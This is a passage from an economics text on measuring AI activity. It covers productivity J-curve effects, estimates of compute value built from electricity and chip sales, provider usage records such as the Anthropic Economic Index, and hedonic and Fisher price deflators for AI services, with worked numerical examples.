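Leaving out training and reorganisation distorts productivity statistics as well as investment statistics. In their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a new general-purpose technology makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. Firms initially divert staff and equipment into building know-how that statistics do not count as output. When that know-how later helps them produce more, it is not counted as an input either.

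Suppose a firm uses inputs worth 100 throughout and produces 100 before it adopts AI. It then diverts inputs worth 5 from production to learning how to use AI, and its recorded output falls to 95. Later the know-how adds 8 a year to output, but keeping it up to date takes inputs worth 1, so recorded output is 107.

| | Before AI | Building know-how | Using know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 107 |
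| Know-how produced, unrecorded | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 108 |
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of know-how, unrecorded | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total inputs | 100 | 100 | 108 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity drops by 5% while the firm is building its know-how, then rises to 7% above its starting point. True productivity never changes, because the firm has simply invested in an asset and then used it. In simplified notation, the correction is:

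true productivity growth ≈ measured productivity growth + s_I × g_I − s_K × g_K

s_I is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and g_I is its growth. s_K is the share of income that the unrecorded asset earns, and g_K is the growth of that asset. The products s_I g_I and s_K g_K are changes as a percentage of output. In the building phase, unrecorded investment rises from 0 to 5, which adds 5 points and cancels the measured fall. In the next phase, it drops from 5 to 1, which subtracts 4 points, and the services of know-how rise from 0 to 8, which subtracts another 8 and cancels the rest of the measured rise of 12.

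The size of the later correction depends on how much the know-how is worth. The table counts all 8 as the return on an asset. But if the building phase lasted only a year, the know-how cost 5 and yields a net 7 every year, an unusually high return of 140%. An economist who valued it at cost, with a 10% return and upkeep of 1, would count its services as an input of only 1.5 a year. True productivity would then be 108 ÷ 101.5, or 6.4% above its starting level, and the measured gain of 7% would be nearly right. The fall to 95 would be just as misleading as before.

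Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to American data and found that the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after adjusting for intangible assets connected with computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of those assets from share prices. If investors value a company at several dollars more for each extra dollar of computers it owns, the difference may reflect the know-how that goes with the computers.

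### An explanation that fits every result

Unmeasured know-how can be used to explain any productivity figure. If productivity falls after firms adopt AI, the fall can be attributed to investment in know-how, and if it rises, the rise can be attributed to the returns on that investment. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had a small effect on American productivity so far, which is consistent with a J-curve but equally consistent with AI not yet having done much. In the first year, an AI project that fails looks the same as a reorganisation that will bring returns in three years, since both use up staff time and produce nothing that firms can sell.

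Share prices are a poor check on estimates of intangible capital during a boom, because they reflect investors' hopes for AI and the profits of companies that face little competition, as well as the value of any know-how. A method that infers hidden assets from high share prices would give larger estimates in a bubble.

Simple arithmetic limits how much the J-curve can explain. With a GDP of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, unrecorded investment has to rise by $300 billion in a year to hide one percentage point of productivity growth. Hiding another point the next year takes a further $300 billion rise, because the correction depends on the growth of investment. After three years, firms would be spending $900 billion a year more on unrecorded know-how than at the start, which is more than Santiago Calderón's estimate of all American investment in data in 2024. They would have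 to spend even more than that, because the know-how from the first two years would already be raising recorded output. Hiding a tenth of a point would take a tenth as much, which is far more plausible.

Direct measurement would be better. Before anyone knows whether firms' AI projects have succeeded, statistical agencies could ask them how many hours their staff spent on AI training and on redesigning work, and how much they paid consultants for the same work. If the J-curve is right, firms that spent more should at first do worse than similar firms and later do better, while firms that bought the same AI tools without reorganising should show little of either effect. Economists would need to say in advance roughly when the gains should arrive, because otherwise any disappointing result could be explained by saying it is too early.

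Syverson had used this kind of comparison in a 2017 article on the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. Some economists thought the slowdown was an illusion because statistics were missing the benefits of digital technology. He reasoned that, if so, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that produced or used more of that technology, and found that it was not. The same test would work for AI once enough countries have comparable data on its use.

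How quickly know-how goes out of date also matters. If a firm has to redesign its work for every new model, its know-how may lose value almost as fast as the model, leaving little future benefit. Zhang and colleagues find that the typical application on OpenRouter uses a new frontier version heavily within about a week of its appearance there. This small piece of evidence suggests that developers' know-how survives a change of model. But these developers are software companies that chose a marketplace built for switching, and a hospital or an insurer may find switching much harder.

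## Estimating AI activity from chips, electricity and usage records

Anyone can look up sales on a marketplace such as OpenRouter, but most AI runs under private contracts or inside the companies that built it. All of it needs chips and electricity, and economists can estimate both without waiting for a survey or a new industry code. AI companies also keep records of what customers do with their models, and some publish parts of them.

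### From electricity to dollars

Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much compute, or computing work by AI chips, American data centres provide and what it would cost to rent. They count it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic is one of the companies whose computing the estimates cover.)

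One method starts with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. It uses each chip's power rating and a dataset of the chips in large clusters to calculate how many hours each type of chip must have run to use that much electricity. It then multiplies the hours by an hourly rental price for each type.

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts all year and has equal numbers of two types of chip. The older chip needs 0.8 kilowatts and the newer one 1.4, including cooling and other equipment. A pair needs 2.2 kilowatts, so the data centre runs about 45,500 pairs, and the chips of each type run for a total of about 400 million hours in the year. If the older chip rents for $1 an hour and the newer one for $2, the year's computing is worth about $1.2 billion.

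A mistake about the mix of chips would affect the dollar estimate less than the computing estimate. An economist who assumed all the chips were new would get $1.25 billion, close to the figure for the true mix, because the newer chip rents for more but also uses more power. But if the newer chip does three times as much work per hour, the economist would count 626 million hours on the newer chip, when the true mix provides the equivalent of 530 million.

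Korinek and McKelvey apply rental prices even to chips that nobody rents, such as those Google uses for its own models. National accountants do the same for houses when they count the rent that owner-occupiers would otherwise pay. The method also covers free chatbots, because they use chips and electricity too.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute ($ billion) | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
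| Compute (million H100-equivalents) | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |
| Spending per H100-equivalent ($) | 33,900 | 26,500 | 20,500 |

Spending grew by about 144% a year and physical compute by about 213%, so compute slightly more than tripled each year. The last row is the first row divided by the second. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, so the 40% fall in spending per unit of compute comes entirely from newer chips that do more work per dollar.

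### One gigawatt, worked through

To see how much depends on each assumption, suppose a data centre draws 1 gigawatt, each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts all in, the chips run all year, and an hour of chip time costs $2.

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 714,000 chips

714,000 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 6.3 billion GPU-hours

6.3 billion GPU-hours × $2 ≈ $12.5 billion

The 1.4 kilowatts is close to the 1.45 kilowatts that a formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives for an H100, which is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The formula multiplies the chip's own rating of 700 watts by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and the network, then by about 1.14 for cooling and other losses.

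| Assumption changed | GPU-hours (billion) | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 1.75 kilowatts per chip | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Chips run 70% of the time | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| $1.50 an hour | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| $2.50 an hour | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 1.75 kilowatts, 70% and $1.50 together | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The 1.75 kilowatts comes from a cruder rule, which multiplies a chip's power rating by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building. Epoch AI uses this rule to estimate that all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the two prices as the ends of the likely range for what Anthropic paid per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. The 70% is hypothetical. Because the method multiplies and divides its inputs, errors that push the estimate in the same direction compound, and three ordinary changes cut it by more than half.

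OpenAI's figures provide a rough check. Its computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, and it reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. If capacity grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 1.1 gigawatts for the computing equipment, or 1.3 with cooling. OpenAI therefore spent about $12.7 billion per gigawatt, including cooling, almost the same as in the illustration.

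A company's electricity bill would be a poor measure of its AI activity. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that power for American AI computing cost $11.9 billion in 2025, about 5% of the value of the computing itself. Electricity use is still a useful indicator because utilities meter it and chips cannot run without it.

### Prices, forecasts and chip sales

Two simplifications could distort Korinek and McKelvey's growth rates. Their electricity projections date from 2024, so the figure for 2025 depends on a forecast. They also apply the lowest contract price they could find for each chip to every year. Epoch AI reports that an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. If all computing in 2023 cost 50% more than Korinek and McKelvey assume, spending that year was $55 billion and grew fourfold by 2025, not sixfold. A higher price would not change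 their estimates of physical compute.

Compute prices have since risen. Korinek and McKelvey mention the increase, and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Using the old prices would now understate spending.

Korinek and McKelvey check their results against chip sales. They add up the chips that the leading producers have delivered each quarter, assume that owners use them at a constant intensity, and value the computing that this stock provides. They find that this worldwide estimate agrees with their American one after adjusting for the difference in coverage.

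The growth rates agree less well than the levels. By this measure, worldwide spending rose by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, or more than tenfold over the two years, while American spending rose sixfold. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. If America had that share of spending in 2025 and both growth rates were right, American spending in 2023 would have been about 30% larger than the whole world's.

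Missing chips probably explain much of the discrepancy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the kind of data behind the cross-check, covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. A stock estimated from these sales is therefore too small in 2023, which overstates growth in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the stock grows so quickly that recent shipments make up most of it, so the missing chips have little effect on the estimated stock in 2025.

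The chip sales figures are themselves estimates, which Epoch AI pieces together from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

Estimates based on electricity and spending can also differ for the same company. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

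The gap is wider for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that it pays less because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google. It also warns that OpenAI's estimate of a competitor may be biased. Scaling OpenAI's bill in proportion to power would have put Anthropic's at $12 billion, more than 75% above the reported figure.

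### Training and inference

AI companies use chips for training, which builds or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to produce answers. Economists need to separate the two because training a new model is investment, while businesses buy much of the output of inference as an intermediate input. Korinek and McKelvey found almost no data on the split and assume that half of compute goes to each, counting experiments and other research as training.

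The assumption that compute is split evenly between research and inference fits OpenAI better in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 but gave research and development a larger share in 2024. If the whole American industry had devoted two thirds of its compute to research and training in 2024 and half in 2025, its spending on inference would have risen from $30 billion to $110 billion, or 3.6 times. A fixed even split gives 2.4 times.

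Company accounts do not provide a definitive measure of AI activity. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra reports a further $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and cautions that the expense includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests.

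The boundary between research and customer use is also unclear in principle. When a developer has one model write practice problems for training the next, the chips run the same kind of computation as when a model answers a customer. Korinek and McKelvey count that work as research, but metering the chips could not separate it from customer use.

### Idle chips and better software

Statisticians also have to know how hard the chips work, and the likely error depends on which data they start from. A chip that is switched off uses no electricity, so an estimate based on electricity correctly leaves it out. But power ratings are maximums. If working chips draw only 80% of the assumed power on average, the electricity in the 1-gigawatt example supports 7.8 billion GPU-hours, so the estimate is a fifth too low.

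Estimates from chip sales are more likely to be too high, because they can include chips that don't yet have a building or a power connection. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records its sale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that growth rate, ignoring a one-quarter delay overstates the working stock by about 30%.

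Even an exact count of GPU-hours would not measure how much AI people receive. If engineers halve the number of chips needed to run a model and customers ask the same questions as before, compute falls by half but customers get the same service. Korinek and McKelvey need a price index to correct for such gains. Their physical measure also compares chips only by how many calculations they can perform, leaving out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips, so they think it understates how much hardware has improved.

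Soto and colleagues note that the large cloud companies' publicly reported capital expenditure includes projects unrelated to AI. It also excludes the data-centre space they lease, and because they are leasing more of it, the total could increasingly understate the AI buildout.

### Where the chips are and who uses them

If a German insurer sends claims to a model running in Virginia, Korinek and McKelvey count the computing as American production, as in GDP. MUFG estimates that the European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, but European companies may account for a much larger share of AI use, because they can rent computing power from abroad.

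The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google also develops its own models, so it rents some of its chips to a direct competitor.

Epoch AI's central estimates for five leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The world had more than 15 million, so a statistic covering only these developers would miss more than half of AI compute, including chips used to choose advertisements or run other companies' models.

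Contracts can make it unclear who is using a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute, records all the revenue as its own, and treats the cloud companies' share as a cost. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows the two companies' accounts, so it treats similar sales in opposite ways. It estimates that this choice may change its figures for the two developers by 10–25%.

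### What AI companies know about their customers

AI companies can see which tasks people give their models, which electricity data doesn't show. The most detailed published record is the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic builds it by running automated classifiers on samples of conversations with its Claude models. The classifiers match each work conversation to a task, then to the occupation that usually performs it.

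The index has become more detailed with each edition. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks in January, with the ten most common, mostly coding, making up 24% of conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced the earlier seven-day samples with continuous sampling and began sorting conversations by what they produce. Explanations were the most common product, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends.

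Much business use passes through the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through the API was automation, in which the customer hands over a whole task, compared with about half of use on the Claude website. Business use through the API comes closest to the intermediate inputs of the national accounts, but the published results describe the tasks, not the customers' industries.

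The index shows how much people in each country use Claude and how they use it. According to the 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, coding made up more than half of use in India but about a third worldwide. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier. A country where people prefer another company's chatbot will look like a light user of AI in the index.

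Matching tasks to occupations can also mislead. Anthropic linked the June index to a survey of about 9,700 users and found that managers were 23% of respondents, while only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. When a manager asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet or write a program, the session is counted under another occupation. An economist using only the task data could easily conclude that managers hardly use AI.

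EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a November study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on data analysis. The share of sessions devoted to a task is therefore a poor guide to its share of researchers' work.

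OpenAI and Microsoft have published different measures of AI use. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT sorted messages from consumer accounts by topic and purpose, and found that more than 70% were unrelated to work by mid-2025. It left out business accounts, which matter most for intermediate use. Microsoft's 2025 reports on AI adoption estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use AI tools, based on use of Microsoft's own products and adjusted for differences in access to computers and the internet. These estimates allow comparisons between countries, but they don't measure how much each person uses AI.

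### Why tokens are a poor unit of value

Sellers usually charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text of about a word or less, but total tokens are a poor measure of AI activity, much as the number of pages a law firm prints is a poor measure of its work. Suppose a firm summarises contracts with a model that uses 50,000 tokens per contract and charges $1 per million tokens, or 5 cents per contract. It then switches to a better model that needs only 20,000 tokens but charges $5 per million. The firm now uses 60% fewer tokens but pays twice as much, 10 cents per contract, for a better summary.

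Soto and colleagues warn that raw comparisons of token prices are misleading for the same reason, since more capable models may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for each task. They publish no series of token prices because most pricing is private and posted prices may differ from those in large companies' contracts.

Token totals can also rise without any increase in what users receive. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that models' answers to the same kinds of test question have been getting about 2.2 times longer each year. Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer. If a model uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning to produce a 200-token reply, nearly all of the total is reasoning.

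Some evidence suggests that token use rises to a degree with the value of the work. Anthropic found that the typical work conversation in the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens.

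Wages are also an uncertain measure of what the AI contributed. A pharmacist's question about two drugs may take a few hundred tokens and prevent a serious mistake, while a long conversation about a marketing plan may lead to nothing. Anthropic also counted tokens from its cheapest and most expensive models equally. Multiplying tokens by their prices would fix that problem, but it would produce a revenue figure, which would bring back the problems of double counting and free services.

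### A proposed index for the whole economy

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index that would combine usage records from all the major providers. The idea came from the policy group SeedAI. Providers already count tokens or requests to bill customers. They would convert these counts into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent, so that statisticians could add text from one company to images from another. They would also match the counts to customers' locations and North American Industry Classification System codes.

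The index would show which industries and regions use AI most intensively, with little delay and without a new questionnaire for businesses. Providers would remove identifying details and add up the data before sharing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would define how to measure and report tokens. Brookings would combine the data with surveys of firms and workers. Brookings compares the index to GDPNow, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's running forecast of GDP.

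Comparisons of AI use across industries would depend on the rates used to convert images and text into a common unit. Suppose an architecture firm generates 1,000 images and a law firm generates 10 million tokens of text. If statisticians count an image as 1,000 tokens, the law firm uses ten times as much AI as the architects. If they count it as 20,000, the architects use twice as much as the law firm. Statisticians could base the rate on computing cost, price or file size, and each choice could produce a different ranking of industries. They would also have to keep revising a rate based on cost as models became cheaper to run.

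The industry codes raise a problem familiar from input–output tables. When a software company builds a model into its product, the model's provider knows the software company but not its customers, so the index would record all their use under software. The index would also miss a hospital that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers, because no provider would record that use. The index could therefore give a good picture of who buys tokens directly, but economists would still need supply and use tables to find out whose products contain them.

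The index would still help in comparing the timing of AI use and productivity growth. Brookings argues that if the two rise together in an industry, better technology is a more likely cause than firms cutting staff because of weak demand. This evidence would be suggestive at best, since firms might adopt AI and cut staff at the same time for the same reason.

### Who controls the records

Companies that use AI have good reasons to keep their usage private. Competitors could learn about a drug company's project before its announcement from a sudden rise in the company's AI use. Removing names may not be enough in a small region. If one insurer accounts for most of the insurance industry there, the industry total shows roughly how much AI that insurer used. Statistical agencies normally withhold such figures, and Brookings wants protections similar to those that apply to the Census Bureau's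 confidential data. But withholding more figures would leave more gaps in the detailed breakdown by industry and region that makes the index attractive.

Usage is hard to compare across providers because Anthropic counts conversations, OpenAI counts messages and Microsoft counts people. A single conversation may contain one request or a hundred. In the June index, the typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of exchange, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Shifting this work from chat to Claude Code would therefore sharply reduce the number of messages even if people produced as many blog posts.

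Changes in method can also look like changes in behaviour. PPC Land reports that the share of automation in Anthropic's API data fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026 because Anthropic changed how it classified workflows. A reader who compared the two figures might have concluded that businesses were delegating less work to AI.

Providers also have a commercial interest in the results, because they benefit if investors and governments believe that heavy token use goes with valuable work. Such a finding may still be true, but outsiders cannot check it without the conversations, and the provider decides which questions to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that data on real-world use is concentrated in a few laboratories, and that the laboratories' published analyses often address their own questions. Outsiders can study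 public collections of conversations, but these lean towards casual use.

Anthropic responded with a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. Anthropic collected the data and the researchers independently analysed the aggregate results, so customers' conversations stayed inside the company. To build a regular series, a statistical agency would have to collect the same data from every large provider, using definitions that no provider could change on its own.

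## Price indexes for AI services

When spending on AI doubles, buyers may be getting twice as much AI, or the same amount at twice the price. To separate the two, statisticians divide spending by a price index, called a deflator. If spending doubles while prices halve, the real quantity quadruples. Price changes are straightforward to measure for flour, because a kilo of flour changes little from year to year. An AI model may have a better successor within months, often at the same price, so estimates of real AI output depend heavily on how statisticians treat the improvement.

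### Matched models and hedonic indexes

Suppose a developer sells model A for $3 per million tokens and in June releases model B, which is twice as capable, at the same price. A matched-model index compares only products that were on sale in both months. From May to June, it includes only model A, whose price does not change. From June to July, it includes both models, and neither price changes. The index stays flat, although $3 now buys twice the capability.

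The method works better when sellers have to discount old products. If model A's price fell to $1.50 when B arrived, the index would fall too. But AI developers rarely discount old models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of prices on the marketplace OpenRouter, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that most closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run, keep their launch price for as long as they are sold. They also found that a new version often costs about the same as the one before.

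A hedonic index estimates the price of quality itself, using a regression such as:

log p = α + βθ + δ(t) + ε

Here p is a model's price in month t, θ is its capability, and β measures how much price rises with capability. The term δ(t) is common to all models on sale that month, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. If δ falls, a given level of capability has become cheaper. The change in δ equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability, so δ can fall even when no seller cuts a price.

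Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied both methods to the same market. Zhu recovered monthly prices from archived web pages and estimated each model's capability from its scores on dozens of benchmark tests. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole hedonic decline came from better models. Half of that decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

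The accuracy of the 40% estimate depends on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on that scale, and Zhu found that six of them behave differently for models released in different years, possibly because the questions were in newer models' training data. Dropping the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but reduced the estimated price fall from 40% to 29% a year. A hedonic index depends on the distances between models on the scale, so it can change even when their order doesn't. Zhu's six estimates of the annual decline range from 29% to 59%, and two of them are statistically compatible with no decline.

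### The Fisher formula

An index of many products also needs weights. In a hypothetical market, buyers choose between an ordinary and an advanced tier of AI.

| | Price last month ($ per million tokens) | Tokens last month (million) | Price this month ($ per million tokens) | Tokens this month (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 100 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Advanced | 10.00 | 10 | 5.00 | 40 |

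Last month's purchases cost $200 then and would cost $130 now, a fall of 35%. This month's purchases cost $280 and would have cost $500 last month, a fall of 44%. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

F = √[(Σp₁q₀ ÷ Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₁)]

The p's are prices and the q's are quantities, with 0 for last month and 1 for this month. In the example, F is √(0.65 × 0.56), or 0.60, so prices fell by 40%. Multiplying the monthly results together gives a chained index, the kind that BEA adopted in 1996.

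Spending in the example rose by 40%, from $200 to $280. Dividing 1.40 by the price index of 0.60 gives a 2.3-fold rise in real output, although token use rose by only 27%. The average price per million tokens rose from $1.82 to $2.00 because many buyers moved to the advanced tier.

### How spending growth of 2.45 becomes output growth of 39

Korinek and McKelvey built their inference deflator from the OpenRouter data of Demirer and colleagues. In these data, models are grouped into tiers by their score on an index that combines eight benchmarks, and the price for each tier is that of its cheapest model. Korinek and McKelvey treat each tier as a product and chain the monthly Fisher indexes. On this measure, the price of a token at fixed capability falls by about 97% a year.

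| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dollar, at fixed capability | 1 ÷ 0.0286 | 35-fold rise |
| Answers per dollar, as answers grow 2.2 times longer | 35 ÷ 2.2 | 16-fold rise |
| Spending on inference in 2024 | | 2.45-fold rise |
| Real inference output in 2024 | 2.45 × 15.9 | 39-fold rise |

A 16-fold rise in answers per dollar is a 94% fall in the price per answer. Korinek and McKelvey apply this trend to both 2024 and 2025, so their figures do not show whether prices fell faster in one year than in the other.

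Training needs a different deflator because nobody sells training runs by the token. One approach relies on research finding that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year, so each unit of compute achieves roughly three times as much. Physical compute rose 3.1-fold in 2024, so by this measure training output became almost nine times as large.

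Korinek and McKelvey combine the two by averaging their growth rates, weighted by each activity's share of spending, which they assume is half. Total output then rises about 24-fold in each year. With changes this large, the choice of averaging formula matters. A Fisher index of the same two series would give about 18.5-fold, because it also reflects how cheap inference has become by the end of the year.

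Korinek and McKelvey's deflator could understate the fall in prices because a new top tier, which has no earlier price, enters the index only in the month after it appears. The index therefore includes later price cuts but not the benefit of gaining the new capability. Economists call this the new-goods problem. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's finding that American statistics overstated inflation in telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

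### What the cheapest model in a tier leaves out

Korinek and McKelvey use the price of the cheapest model in each tier, but most buyers pay more. Demirer and colleagues found that models with the same benchmark score differ in price by up to a hundredfold. Open models, which any company can download and run, cost 87% less than closed ones with equal scores, yet they processed only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Buyers presumably value something the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, privacy or skill at a particular job.

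A price index that tracks the lowest price in a tier can fall much faster than one that tracks the cost of the models buyers were using. Suppose a closed model with 75% of a tier's tokens stays at $3 while an open model with the other 25% drops from $1 to 10 cents. The lowest price in the tier has fallen by 90%, but the cost of what buyers were using has fallen by only 9%.

Some evidence does support the 97% figure that Korinek and McKelvey use. Zhu observed the 2025 usage of 56 models on OpenRouter, and the hedonic index for these models fell by 86% when every model counted equally and by 95% when models were weighted by tokens. The uncertainty range for the second figure is 82% to 98%, which includes 97%. The sample is small and comes from the same marketplace as Korinek and McKelvey's data, so it is weak support for applying their figure to the whole industry.

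Benchmark scores may also be a poor measure of quality. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) points out that a model with a strong score cannot necessarily complete tasks in a real job. Estimates of price declines also vary with the benchmark used. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given performance milestone fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by price tier and found far slower declines, with prices halving in about 1.1 years for cheap models (roughly 47% a year) and 1.55 years for mid-range ones (roughly 36% a year).

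Even a perfect test of capability would not measure its value to buyers. Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist, that hedonic adjustment concerns the quality of what sellers produce, while buyers may value extra speed and power less and less. The OpenRouter data offer some support for this. In late 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, when the best models scored above 0.7. Users chose relatively weak models for translation and trivia and stronger ones for programming.

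### Paying the same for a better model

Demirer and colleagues calculate that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens for prompts and between $2 and $4 for answers. Customers had moved to better models, and the score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

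The shift makes the gain harder to interpret, though it does not by itself mean that the deflator is wrong, since in the two-tier example the average price also rose while the Fisher index fell. Suppose a firm paid $1 for a million tokens from a model that was worth $5 to it. A year later the same quality costs 3 cents, but the firm pays $1 for a better model. It could have saved 97 cents by staying with the old quality, so the better model must be worth at least $5.97 to it. The firm's choice is consistent with the model's value to it rising by about a fifth, but a deflator that falls by 97% makes its real purchases more than 30 times as large.

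The adjustment for longer answers is also rough. The deflator uses prompt prices, but the 2.2-fold increase applies to answers, and most models charge more for answers. If a prompt costs $1 and the answer $1.50, making the answer 2.2 times longer raises the total from $2.50 to $4.30, or 1.7-fold. Dividing 35 by 1.7 gives a 20-fold yearly gain. The true adjustment depends on how much text people send and receive.

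An index based on completed tasks would avoid this problem, but Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price per task had fallen or risen, because the counts of tokens per task all came from mid-2026 and could not show how usage had changed. Zhu cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, close to Korinek and McKelvey's 16-fold. That estimate covers the cheapest way to do each task, which again may differ from what most buyers do.

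The next table applies several of these price declines to the same 2.42-fold growth in spending on inference in 2025.

| Deflator | Price fall a year | Growth in real inference output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models (Zhu) | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Hedonic, main estimate (Zhu) | 40% | 4.0-fold |
| Hedonic, fastest estimate (Zhu) | 59% | 5.9-fold |
| Cheapest model per tier, longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 39-fold |

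Only the last row adjusts for answer length. If answers had grown 2.2 times longer in every case, the price per answer would have risen on both the matched-model index and Zhu's main hedonic estimate.

Dividing the cost of compute by the selling price of answers also misstates output when profit margins change. Suppose a provider uses $100 of computing to produce answers that it sells for $150, then cuts the price to $100. The price has fallen by a third, so measured output rises by half, although the chips are producing the same answers. Korinek and McKelvey assume that providers' profit margins were stable, and say that they have little information on them.

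### Official indexes and the price rises of 2026

Korinek and McKelvey's growth estimates stop at 2025, and their trend may not have continued. Zhu's hedonic index rose 5% between January and July 2026 in the central estimate, with a range from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. A statistician who extended the 16-fold trend into 2026 could therefore report an enormous rise in output that the price data do not support. Korinek and McKelvey expect that the recent rise in compute prices could slow the decline in AI prices.

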